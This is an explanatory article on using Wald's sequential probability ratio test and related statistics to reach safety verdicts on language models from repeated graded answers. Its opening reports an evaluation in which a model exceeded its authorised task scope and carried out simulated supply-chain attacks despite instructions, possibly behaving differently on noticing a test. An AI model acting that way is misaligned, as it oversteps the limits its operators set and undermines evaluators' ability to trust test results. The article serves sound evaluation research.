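# Sequential testing for safety verdicts on language models

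## Why does one graded answer not show whether a model is safe?

Sequential testing is a branch of statistics in which the analyst examines data as they arrive and stops once the data support a decision at error rates fixed beforehand. Its classic form is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald introduced in 1945. Evaluators of language models have begun to use the idea for safety verdicts. They give a model the same request repeatedly, grade each answer as safe or unsafe, and stop when the grades justify a conclusion. The published work is recent and scattered, and there seems to be no standard formulation of a sequential safety verdict yet. The closest proposals all start from the observation that a model's safety is a matter of how often it fails.

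On 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated software environments. The evaluation tested whether the model would go outside the scope of a security task and carry out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people build on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Someone who watched a single run of Astra would therefore have seen no completed attack about seven times in ten.

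Even GPT-5.5's result of zero attacks should be reported with its sample size. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* adds that this result came from a smaller set of tests. Sol attacked in 6.3% of runs, and a model with that attack rate would get through 30 runs without an attack about one time in seven. A clean record over a few dozen runs is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is any safer than Sol.

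The rates also depend on the test set-up. When AISI told Astra that anything not specifically listed was out of scope, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, according to Financial Express. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, and it warned that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra describes another scope test, built around difficult or impossible tasks. In that test, Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, which reverses AISI's ranking. Both results can be right, because a failure rate measures a model under particular prompts, instructions, safeguards and environments, and is weak evidence of how it behaves under others.

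### From sampled answers to a failure rate

A language model's answers to the same prompt can vary between runs because the system draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the system uses them to draw one token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens.

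Suppose a model's first token can only begin a refusal or a compliant answer, and the refusal token's logit is 3 higher. At temperature 1, the odds of refusal are e³ to 1, about 20 to 1, so the model starts to comply in 4.7% of draws. At temperature 0.5, the odds are e⁶ to 1, and it starts to comply in 0.25% of draws. Under greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, it never starts to comply, and the evaluator never learns that compliance was the second most likely option.

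A judge then labels each answer safe or unsafe. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model, in which case people call it an LLM judge. Write P(y | x) for the probability that prompt x produces answer y, and let u(y) be 1 if the answer is truly unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The failure rate for that prompt is

p = Σ P(y | x) · u(y),

with the sum running over all possible answers. In words, p is the probability that a fresh answer, drawn under the stated conditions, is unsafe. Nobody can list all the answers, so evaluators estimate p from a finite number of draws. What they observe, strictly, is the flag rate q, the probability that the judge labels a fresh answer unsafe, rightly or wrongly. The two coincide only if the judge's mistakes are absent or cancel out.

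Longjohn and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and under greedy decoding it refused 98. They then drew 50 answers per request at temperature 1. Their best estimate was that only 94 of the requests had a refusal probability above 95%, and at least one had a very low probability. One greedy answer per request had caught the flagrant cases but missed about four requests that the model complies with at least one time in twenty.

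### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) is the fullest attempt to build a safety evaluation that samples answers to each prompt repeatedly. Its method, APST, is modelled on the stress tests that engineers run on electronic parts. The main experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. Each model answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and any answer it did not label safe and coherent, including gibberish, counted as a failure.

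Broadwater also scored the models the usual way, with three answers per prompt at temperature 0. Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, where 1 is perfect. With 100 answers per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 19.5% and 7.8%.

Sampling depth cannot explain all of that contrast. The benchmark score gives half a point to an answer that neither helps much nor clearly refuses. Under the same scoring, the labels from the 100-answer runs would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. An average over three answers per prompt has the same expected value as an average over a hundred, and with some 270 answers per model, chance will not produce a gap of 0.10. The two runs must also differ in their prompts or scoring.

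Broadwater (2026) raises a similar doubt in a shorter account, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. It describes the same four models and sampling depths but about 225 prompts, and it reports up to twofold differences in failure rate between models with similar benchmark scores. Broadwater concludes that shallow evaluation systematically underestimates risk. Yet three answers per prompt were enough to identify the worst model, which failed in about 31.9% of answers, while the other three failed in roughly 7% to 11%.

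Deeper sampling, with more answers per prompt, gives a better estimate of how often each prompt draws an unsafe answer. A prompt that draws an unsafe answer 5% of the time will yield three safe answers in a row 86% of the time, and a hundred in a row less than 1% of the time. As this predicts, Broadwater found that for every model, the share of prompts with no observed failure was lower in the deep runs than in the shallow ones.

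The definition of failure matters about as much as the number of draws. If only harmful answers count, the failure rates in the longer study drop to 5.4% for Gemma and 1.3% for GPT-OSS, since gibberish made up 6.1 points of GPT-OSS's 7.8% failure rate. Temperature did not have a consistent effect. In a calibration run on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main experiment, the rates for three models hardly changed with temperature, while GPT-OSS's fell from about 8% to about 3% as temperature increased.

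### Hypotheses and the fixed-sample test

A verdict is the decision that a test ends with: safe, unsafe or, where the test allows it, inconclusive. An estimated failure rate is not yet a verdict. When people ask for consistency, they may mean that the model behaves safely on nearly every draw, so that its failure rate p is close to zero, or that the evaluation returns the same verdict when someone reruns it. A model that fails half the time behaves very inconsistently, but any decent test will return a verdict of unsafe on every rerun. If a model fails only 5% of the time and the verdict depends on one graded answer, two runs will disagree nearly one time in ten, even though the model's behaviour is more consistent.

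To reach a repeatable verdict, statisticians state two hypotheses before they collect data. Here, the first is that the model's failure rate is at most p0, an acceptable rate, and the second is that it is at least p1, an unacceptable rate. Two errors are then possible. A false alarm, which has probability α, is calling a model unsafe when its failure rate is acceptable. A missed failure, which has probability β, is calling a model safe when its failure rate is unacceptable.

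Suppose an acceptable model fails p0 = 1% of the time, an unacceptable one fails p1 = 5% of the time, and the evaluator will tolerate a 5% chance of each error. One graded answer can't meet those limits, because it will be safe 99% of the time from the acceptable model and 95% of the time from the unacceptable one. A popular shortcut is to require an unbroken run of safe answers. Requiring 59 in a row keeps missed failures within the limit, since a model that fails 5% of the time produces such a run in only 4.8% of attempts. But a model that fails 1% of the time would be rejected in 45% of attempts, so the false alarm rate is far above the 5% limit.

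A fixed-sample test sets both the number of answers and the threshold in advance. For these rates, the smallest test that keeps both errors under 5% uses 181 graded answers and gives an unsafe verdict if five or more are failures. Its binomial error rates are α = 3.6% and β = 4.9%. These figures don't cover models with failure rates between p0 and p1, a range statisticians call the indifference zone. For example, a model with a 3% failure rate gets an unsafe verdict in 63% of runs and a safe one in the rest, so two runs will disagree almost half the time. An evaluator who wants more consistent verdicts in this range has to move the two rates closer together and grade more answers.

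The arithmetic assumes that the sampled answers are independent and share one failure rate. Broadwater makes the same assumption for APST but acknowledges that shared model state or server-side effects may make the answers correlated, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

### What repeated looks do to false alarms

A fixed sample is wasteful when the verdict is clear early. A model that fails half the time will produce its fifth failure after about ten answers. Stopping there is harmless because the remaining 171 answers cannot change the verdict.

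A similar kind of early stopping can lead the evaluator to call an acceptable model unsafe. Suppose the evaluator has no fixed threshold and runs a new significance test after each answer, stopping if a model with a 1% failure rate would produce at least this many failures in no more than 5% of samples of the current size. One failure in the first five answers is enough to stop, since an acceptable model fails at least once in five answers only 4.9% of the time. Two failures are enough if they come within 35 answers, three within 82, and so on. The table shows the probability that the evaluator has already stopped and called the model unsafe when its true failure rate is exactly 1%, which is acceptable.

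| Answers graded | Failures that count as significant | Probability of a false alarm so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.9% |
| 35 | 2 | 8.3% |
| 82 | 3 | 10.9% |
| 137 | 4 | 12.8% |
| 181 | 5 | 13.5% |

Each test has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, but together the tests raise a false alarm in 13.5% of evaluations, compared with 3.6% for a single test at the end. The rate is higher because an unlucky early streak ends the evaluation and decides the verdict, while a lucky streak only leads to more answers and another chance of a false alarm.

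In 1969, Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe published the classic figures on how repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. For normally distributed measurements, equally spaced looks and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 8.3% with two looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten, 24.8% with twenty and 32.0% with fifty. It approaches certainty as the number of looks grows without limit. The effect is smaller but still present when failures are rare, because the failure count seldom changes and most looks give no new chance to cross the significance threshold.

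Stopping early after a run of safe answers can cause the opposite error, a missed failure. Broadwater observed that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt and suggested stopping once they do, but left the stopping rule to future work. Saving money is a reasonable aim, since Broadwater calculated that 50 answers to each of 225 prompts cost about $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three answers to each. But a model that fails on a prompt 5% of the time will still give 20 safe answers in a row in 36% of attempts. The estimated failure rate will then have been zero throughout, so it will look settled even though it is wrong.

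An evaluator who wants to check the results after every answer and still keep the error rates at α and β needs a stopping rule that is fixed before sampling and has thresholds that account for all the checks together. Wald's test provides such a rule.

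## How does Wald's test reach a verdict from graded answers?

Wald's test grew out of wartime weapons testing. Judging a new kind of ordnance meant firing thousands of rounds. A general told W. Allen Wallis, director of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that an experienced observer could often tell much sooner whether the new design was far better or far worse than hoped, and asked for a mechanical rule that would do the same. According to Wallis's recollections, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), he and the economist Milton Friedman worked on the idea in 1943 and then handed it to Abraham Wald, a stronger mathematician in the group. Wald first suspected that sequential tests would be less powerful than existing ones, but within two days he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he could explain how to build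 them.

Wald (1945) published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. A companion article for practitioners, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), describes a set-up that closely fits a safety verdict. The investigator chooses two values of some quantity, such as the percentage of cases with a given characteristic, and a tolerable risk of a wrong decision at each value. For a language model, the characteristic is an unsafe answer, the two values are the acceptable rate p0 and the unacceptable rate p1, and the two risks are α and β.

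Suppose for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that the answers are independent draws with a single failure rate p.

### The running sum

After n graded answers, k of them unsafe, the evaluator can ask how probable that exact sequence of labels was under each of the two rates. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio:

Λ = (p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n − k).

A ratio of 10 means that the observed labels were ten times as probable for a model at the unacceptable rate as for one at the acceptable rate. Because the ratio is a product with one factor per answer, its logarithm is a sum with one term per answer. Each unsafe answer adds ln(p1/p0), which is positive, and each safe answer adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative. The sum starts at zero, and after each answer the evaluator applies one rule:

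- stop with the verdict unsafe if the sum is at or above ln((1 − β)/α);
- stop with the verdict safe if the sum is at or below ln(β/(1 − α));
- otherwise, draw and grade another answer.

Suppose a 2% rate of unsafe answers is acceptable, a 10% rate is unacceptable, and the tolerance for each kind of error is 5%. The boundaries are then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944. An unsafe answer adds ln(0.10/0.02) = ln 5 = 1.609 to the log-likelihood ratio, and a safe answer adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.0852. One unsafe answer therefore counts as much as almost 19 safe ones, which is reasonable because most answers are safe under both hypotheses, so a safe answer does little to distinguish them.

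If every answer is safe, the sum reaches the lower boundary at the 35th answer, because 34 safe answers take it only to −2.895. If the first two answers are both unsafe, the sum stands at 3.219 and the test ends there. Most runs fall somewhere between, and the evaluator can work out all the stopping points before sampling starts:

| Unsafe answers so far | Verdict is unsafe if the latest of them came no later than answer | Verdict is safe if the count is still this low at answer |
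|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 |
| 1 | – | 55 |
| 2 | 5 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 95 |
| 4 | 45 | 115 |
| 5 | 64 | 135 |

With this table, the evaluator doesn't need to calculate logarithms during the evaluation. Suppose the 12th and 30th answers are unsafe and all the others are safe. The sum is 0.67 after the 12th answer and 0.83 after the 30th, then falls until the 75th answer, when the verdict is safe. If both unsafe answers had come within the first five, the verdict would have been unsafe. The sum depends only on the number of safe and unsafe answers so far, but their order determines which boundary it reaches first.

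The popular shortcut of requiring an unbroken run of safe answers is an extreme case of the same test. It sets the acceptable rate of unsafe answers, p0, to zero, which makes ln(p1/p0) infinite, so a single unsafe answer ends the evaluation. This is why the shortcut rejects so many nearly harmless models.

### Why the boundaries sit where they do

The choice of boundaries rests on a short argument, which *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, gives in full. Consider every sequence of labels that ends in an unsafe verdict. When the test stops, each of these sequences has a likelihood ratio of at least B, the upper boundary before taking logarithms. So each is at least B times as probable at rate p1 as at rate p0. Adding them all up, the chance of an unsafe verdict at p1 is at least B times the chance of an unsafe verdict at p0. If α′ and β′ are the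 error rates that the test really has, this means

1 − β′ ≥ B × α′.

The same reasoning at the lower boundary A gives β′ ≤ A × (1 − α′). If the sum always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities. Solving them for the boundaries that produce the desired α and β gives Wald's values, B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

This argument holds no matter when the test stops or how often the evaluator has checked the results, because it covers every sequence that ends in an unsafe verdict, whether at the second answer or the two-hundredth. The test therefore avoids the inflated false alarm rate that comes from applying an ordinary significance test after every answer.

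The guarantee also holds for models with failure rates below p0 (2%) or above p1 (10%). Changing a label from unsafe to safe can only lower the sum, so a model below 2% has a smaller chance of a false alarm than one at exactly 2%, and a model above 10% has a smaller chance of passing than one at exactly 10%.

### Overshoot

The sum rarely lands exactly on a boundary. For example, two early failures take it to 3.219, past the boundary of 2.944. This excess, called overshoot, makes Wald's boundaries approximate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, give the limits that hold even with overshoot. The actual false alarm rate is at most α/(1 − β), the actual rate of missed failures is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. At most one of the two rates can therefore exceed its target, and with 5% targets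 it cannot go above 5.26%.

For safe/unsafe labels, a computer can calculate the actual error rates by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in each verdict, so the bounds aren't needed. In the running example, the false alarm rate is 3.0% and the rate of missed failures is 4.9%. The rates differ because the steps differ in size. The test reaches an unsafe verdict only on an unsafe answer, which moves the sum by 1.609 and can carry it well past the boundary, so the evidence is usually stronger than the test required. It reaches a safe verdict on a safe answer, which moves the sum by only 0.0852, so the sum barely passes the boundary.

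An evaluator who wants both limits guaranteed can use slightly wider boundaries, ln(1/α) and ln β. Fischer and Ramdas call this the conservative version. In the example, the boundaries move from ±2.944 to ±2.996. This changes the test only slightly. An unbroken run of safe answers ends the test after 36 answers instead of 35, and two failures end it only if they come within the first four answers. The approximate boundaries remain common, and Fischer and Ramdas note that R packages for the test have used them.

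Fischer and Ramdas propose a method that recovers some of the evidence that overshoot wastes. At each answer, it multiplies the likelihood ratio by the largest factor that still keeps the error guarantee once any excess over the boundary is trimmed off. In their simulations with normally distributed data, the adjusted test kept both error rates within their limits and needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate version. The gain is less certain for safe/unsafe labels, where the ratio moves in jumps and there may be no factor that uses up the error allowance exactly. Fischer and Ramdas recommend the ordinary test with exact boundaries wherever calculating them is feasible, which it usually is with binary labels.

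### How many answers the test needs

The number of answers varies from run to run, so its average is more useful. When a sum stops at a random time, its average final value equals the average number of steps multiplied by the average step size. Wald used this identity to derive the average number of answers.

At the acceptable rate of 2%, ignoring overshoot, the sum ends at +2.944 in 5% of runs and at −2.944 in 95%, so its average final value is −2.650. The average step is 0.02 × 1.609 − 0.98 × 0.0852 = −0.0513. Dividing the average final value by the average step gives an average of about 52 answers. At the unacceptable rate of 10%, the average step is +0.0843, and the same calculation gives about 31 answers. The test identifies bad models faster here because each failure adds so much to the sum.

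Near a failure rate of 5%, unsafe and safe answers cancel out on average, so the sum has no tendency to rise or fall. It still fluctuates, and by a second identity, the average squared value of the sum at the end equals the average number of steps times the variance of a step. The variance is about 0.137, so the test takes an average of 2.944² / 0.137, or about 63 answers.

The usual normal approximation for a fixed-sample test with the same targets gives 82 answers. Both calculations are rough, and exact ones change the picture somewhat:

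| True failure rate | Average answers, ignoring overshoot | Average answers, exact | Fixed-sample test, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 | 55 | 89 |
| 5% | 63 | 77 | 89 |
| 10% | 31 | 38 | 89 |

The exact fixed-sample test grades 89 answers and returns an unsafe verdict if five or more are unsafe. Wald's test needs 38% fewer answers than this for a model at the acceptable rate, 57% fewer for a model at the unacceptable rate, and only 14% fewer for a model in between. Stopping the fixed-sample test at its fifth unsafe answer gives part of the saving on bad models without any sequential theory. This takes about 49 answers on average for a model that answers unsafely 10% of the time. Wald's test has a larger advantage for a model at 2%, where stopping the fixed-sample test early saves almost nothing.

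Wald's test reduces the number of answers needed proportionally, so ruling out rare failures still takes many answers. Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.01% and the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, with the same 5% error limits. Even if the model never fails, a safe verdict takes 3,270 answers. When a failure happens only once in a thousand draws, each safe answer provides so little information about it that no stopping rule can reach the verdict with few answers.

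### The sense in which the test is optimal

Wald conjectured, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. According to the MIT notes, this result is unexpectedly strong, since one might have thought that a test could save observations under one hypothesis by using more under the other. The result also covers fixed-sample tests. Compared with these, the sequential test reduces the average number of observations by 50% or more in many cases, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*.

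The theorem assumes that the observations are independent and share one distribution, and that there are exactly two candidate distributions. A safety evaluation can easily break these conditions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the inequalities for the error rates still hold with dependent observations if the analyst can compute the correct likelihood ratio, but the formulas for the average number of observations do not. An evaluator of a language model would seldom know the correct ratio, because that would require a model of how one answer depends on the others.

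The theorem compares Wald's test only with tests that match its actual error rates, which in the running example are 3.0% and 4.9%. A test with a false-alarm rate at the full 5% allowed might finish sooner, and the theorem does not rule this out. This is why Fischer and Ramdas say that Wald's approximate boundaries guarantee neither the error rates nor the smallest sample.

For safety work, the theorem's most important limit is that it covers only the two rates p0 and p1, while a real model's failure rate can be anything. At rates in between, the average number of answers needed can even exceed the size of the fixed-sample test, as the Encyclopedia notes. This does not happen in the example with 5% error limits. But if the evaluator tightens both limits to 0.1%, the same rough formulas give an average of about 348 answers for a model with a failure rate near 5%, against 289 for a fixed sample,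 so an evaluator who met such a borderline model would have been better off with the fixed sample.

### Tests designed for the middle

In the 1950s Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest average sample size at the failure rate where that average is largest, given the same limits on the two errors. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) plots the boundaries of such a test for a coin-flipping problem. They start further apart than Wald's and then close in until they meet, so the test needs more evidence to stop early but has a maximum number of observations.

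The exact solution was long thought to require heavy computation. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, wrote a program that finds it numerically for yes/no data and published the code. Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT is a simpler approximation. It adds a third failure rate p* between p0 and p1 and runs two one-sided tests at once, taking the verdict of whichever finishes first. One test stops with an unsafe verdict when the evidence favours p* over p0 strongly enough, and the other stops with a safe verdict when the evidence favours p* over p1 strongly enough.

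In the running example, with p* at 5% and each one-sided test stopping at a likelihood ratio of 20, the 2-SPRT takes at least 56 answers to reach a safe verdict, compared with 35 for Wald's test, and at least four failures to reach an unsafe verdict, compared with two. But it never takes more than 166 answers. Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, found no packaged implementation of the 2-SPRT and wrote their own.

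The choice between the two depends on which models the evaluator expects to see. If most are clearly good or clearly bad, Wald's test will usually need fewer graded answers. If many are close to the line between passing and failing, as one might expect when developers train against the same kind of evaluation, the Kiefer–Weiss criterion is probably the better choice.

### What a cap on the number of answers costs

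Wald's test ends with probability one, and the chance that it is still running shrinks geometrically as answers accumulate, but the number of answers has no fixed maximum. For a model with a 5% failure rate, 24% of runs in the example go past 100 answers and about 4% go past 200. Most evaluators have a budget, which a long run may exceed. Peisakoff and Tukey (1950), reviewing Wald's book in *Book Reviews*, observed that a neat testing schedule might be worth more than the smallest average number of tests.

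Suppose the evaluator caps the test at 100 answers. At that point 6.6% of runs are unfinished for a model at 2%, and 4.8% for a model at 10%. Every unfinished run has four, five or six unsafe answers. The evaluator must decide beforehand what to do with them, and the choice matters more than it might seem:

| Rule at answer 100 | False alarms at 2% | Missed failures at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, keep sampling | 3.0% | 4.9% |
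| Safe if the sum is below zero (four or five unsafe) | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| Safe only with four unsafe | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Inconclusive | 2.8% | 4.6% |

Deciding by the sign of the sum pushes missed failures well above the 5% limit, because a count of five failures leaves the sum at −0.04, almost a tie, and the rule calls every such case safe. Treating five failures as unsafe brings both errors close to 5% again. In this example, then, a cap at 100 raises the error rates very little if the evaluator sets the final threshold with some care, but considerably if nobody checks it.

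Calling a capped run inconclusive when it reaches no boundary keeps both error rates below their limits, because the run cannot then produce a wrong answer. But someone still has to decide whether to deploy the model. If the default is to deploy, an inconclusive verdict has the same effect as a safe one, and the rate of missed failures is 9.4%.

### Would a second run give the same verdict?

Suppose a second evaluator repeats the whole procedure on the same model with fresh answers. If the chance of a safe verdict is s, the two runs agree with probability s² + (1 − s)². With errors of exactly 5%, that is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, at both p0 and p1. The actual error rates of the example are a little lower, so agreement is a little higher:

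| True failure rate | Chance of a safe verdict | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 94% |
| 3% | 89% | 81% |
| 5% | 54% | 50% |
| 7% | 22% | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 91% |

If a model's failure rate is 5%, two evaluators who follow the same protocol correctly will reach opposite verdicts half the time. Neither verdict counts as an error under α or β, because 5% lies in the indifference zone between 2% and 10%. By choosing those limits, the evaluators declared that either verdict would be tolerable for a model in that zone.

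Any test that always ends in one of two verdicts will be equally likely to return either one at some failure rate between p0 and p1. The chance of a safe verdict has to be at least 95% at p0 and at most 5% at p1, and it changes continuously with the failure rate, so it must equal 50% somewhere in between. This applies to a fixed sample of a million answers as well as to Wald's test. The evaluator can choose where that point falls and how narrow the band of unreliable verdicts around it is.

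Narrowing the band takes many more answers. If the evaluator moves the two rates to 4% and 6%, a model at either rate gets the same verdict about 90% of the time, though the verdict for a model that fails 5% of the time is still close to a coin toss. The rough formulas give averages of about 660 answers at 4%, 580 at 6% and just over 1,000 near 5%. The gap between the rates is a quarter of what it was, and the average in the middle is 16 times as large. In *CONSOL*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) apply the test to language models' answers to reasoning problems and also note that closer rates require larger samples.

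Allowing an inconclusive verdict helps in a more limited way. With the cap at 100 answers, a model at 5% gets a safe verdict in 41% of runs, an unsafe one in 36% and an inconclusive one in 24%. Two runs then return the same verdict only 35% of the time, which is worse than before. But the chance that one returns safe and the other unsafe, the kind of disagreement that causes harm when people have to act on the result, drops from 50% to 29%.

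In the uncapped example, two runs disagree 50% of the time at a failure rate of 5%, but only 6% of the time at 2% and 9% at 10%. Opposite verdicts are therefore fairly good evidence that the model's failure rate is inside the indifference zone, and reporting that, along with the counts, would be more useful than picking one of the verdicts.

Picking one result from several runs makes a sound test unsound. If a developer reruns the evaluation after an unsafe verdict and keeps the second result, a model that fails 10% of the time passes in 9.5% of cases, nearly double the rate for a single run. With up to five attempts, it passes in 22% of cases. The boundaries control the errors of only one run, so the stopping rule also has to limit the number of runs.

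## How has Wald's test been set up for language models?

To run Wald's test on a language model, evaluators have to decide what counts as one observation, which two hypotheses to compare and which mistakes to limit. Five recent versions make these choices differently. Two compare a failure rate or a success rate with a limit, as a safety verdict does. Two look for the answer a model gives most often, and one looks for agreement in a debate between models.

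### Testing a rate against a limit

Evaluations can easily show that a model can do something dangerous, but they rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi on the 2026 programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, tests for absence by trying to reject the hypothesis that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at least as often as some policy-relevant threshold. Each observation is an independent trial in which the model succeeds or fails at the task. They call the threshold p0, but it corresponds to the unacceptable rate, p1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis means declaring a capability absent when it is present, which is a missed failure.

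Ruling out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials with no successes. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results came from too few trials to support the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied.

They also derive a sequential procedure from Wald's test, and corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The sequential procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. That is plausible, since in the example with rates of 2% and 10%, Wald's test needed 38% fewer answers than a fixed sample for a model whose rate was 2%.

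How many trials Wald's test saves depends on the fixed plan it replaces. If a test may wrongly clear a model with a 10% success rate at most 5% of the time, it needs at least 29 trials to declare the capability absent, because such a model gets through 28 trials without a success 5.2% of the time. A fixed plan that requires 29 trials without a success already achieves this minimum. Wald's test with its lower rate set at 2% needs 35 trials to clear a model that never succeeds, six more than the fixed plan. It saves trials only compared with fixed plans that allow an occasional success. Evaluators need that allowance if they don't want one rare success, or one mistake by the judge, to settle the verdict.

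The number of trials needed also depends on the lower rate, at which the capability counts as absent. With a threshold of 10% and error limits of 5%, a test in which the model never shows the capability ends after 31 trials if the lower rate is 1%, and after 55 if it is 5%. Wald's guarantee holds for this kind of test as long as the trials are independent and the evaluator fixes both rates beforehand.

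*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a single-author technical report, applies Wald's test to agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The test checks whether an agent has got worse after a change to its prompt, tools or model. Each observation is a complete run of the agent on one scenario, and an evaluator marks the run as acceptable or not. One hypothesis is that the agent passes at least a share θ of its runs, and the other is that it passes at most θ − δ, where δ is the smallest drop worth detecting. Setting θ to 98% and δ to 8 percentage points gives the running example's failure rates of 2% and 10%. A false alarm is a fail verdict on an agent that meets the threshold θ, and a missed failure is a pass verdict on one that is δ or more below it.

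Early stopping is attractive because agent runs are expensive. Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a frontier model at $5 to $15, so running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In a worked example, θ is 90%, δ is 10 points, and the limits are 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed failures. Bhardwaj reports that a fixed-sample test needs 109 runs, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 for an agent still at 90% and 34 for one that has dropped to 80%. Wald's formula instead gives about 54 in both cases, so sequential testing saves about half the runs whether or not the agent has got worse.

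Wald's guarantee covers this part of the method if the runs are independent. Some providers store responses and return them for identical requests, which would make an agent look more consistent than it is. Bhardwaj counters this by varying the random seed and the temperature between runs. Changing the seed is harmless, but changing the temperature mixes failure rates from different temperatures, so the verdict no longer describes the agent at the one its users will get.

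### Pass, fail or inconclusive

AgentAssay also has a three-valued verdict that does not use Wald's test. It takes a fixed number of runs and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The verdict is pass if the whole interval is at or above θ, fail if it is all below θ, and inconclusive otherwise. If θ is 85% and 90% of runs pass, the verdict is inconclusive with 50 or 100 runs and pass with 200. Inconclusive verdicts will be common at sample sizes that people can afford. With 50 runs, an agent whose true pass rate is 90% would get an inconclusive verdict about 89% of the time.

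AgentAssay's deployment gate releases an agent that passes, blocks one that fails and refers an inconclusive case to a person. This is better than treating inconclusive cases as safe by default. But the software also shows users how many more runs they need after an inconclusive verdict. If they add those runs and recalculate the same interval, they are looking at the data repeatedly without correcting for it.

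The interval and Wald's test can give different verdicts on the same runs. Suppose θ is 90%, δ is 10 points and an agent passes its first 20 runs. Wald's test returns a pass at the 20th run. The interval is 84% to 100%, so its verdict is inconclusive, and the agent would have to pass its first 35 runs for that verdict to become a pass.

The interval test requires evidence that the agent meets the threshold, whereas Wald's test requires only that the runs fit the acceptable rate much better than the unacceptable one. An agent whose true pass rate is exactly 90% should pass Wald's test about 95% of the time but will rarely pass the interval test, however many runs it gets, because the entire interval would have to lie at or above the true rate. A regulator who wants proof that a failure rate is below some limit should therefore set p1 at that limit, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do with their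 threshold, and choose a lower p0.

For each scenario, the deployment gate collects runs under Wald's rule and then compares them with runs from the previous version, using Fisher's exact test or a similar test for two proportions. Those tests assume that the number of runs did not depend on the results. The gate corrects for the number of scenarios but not for the early stopping, so Wald's α and β do not apply to the final verdict.

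Early stopping also leaves the second test short of data. To return a pass, that test needs enough runs to detect a drop of δ with probability 1 − β. By Bhardwaj's formula, detecting a drop from 100% to 90% with 90% probability takes 78 runs of each version. If the sequential rule stops after about 20 clean runs, the gate should mark the result inconclusive and send it to a reviewer. The report also recommends a cap of 30 runs per scenario as adequate for detecting drops of 15 points or more, but by the same formula, detecting a drop from 90% to 75% takes 106 runs of each version.

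An optional warm start, which uses earlier results to start the sum somewhere other than zero, also weakens the guarantee. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this preserves the error rates only if the earlier results come from the same version or one that passes about as often. But a regression test is supposed to find out whether the new version passes about as often. Starting the sum 1 closer to a pass could raise a 10% rate of missed failures to as much as 27%.

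### What the 78% saving measures

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay on five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation), with 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The main result for Wald's test is a 78% saving in runs. In a comparison on four of the models, it stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of the fixed 100, and the number of runs did not vary.

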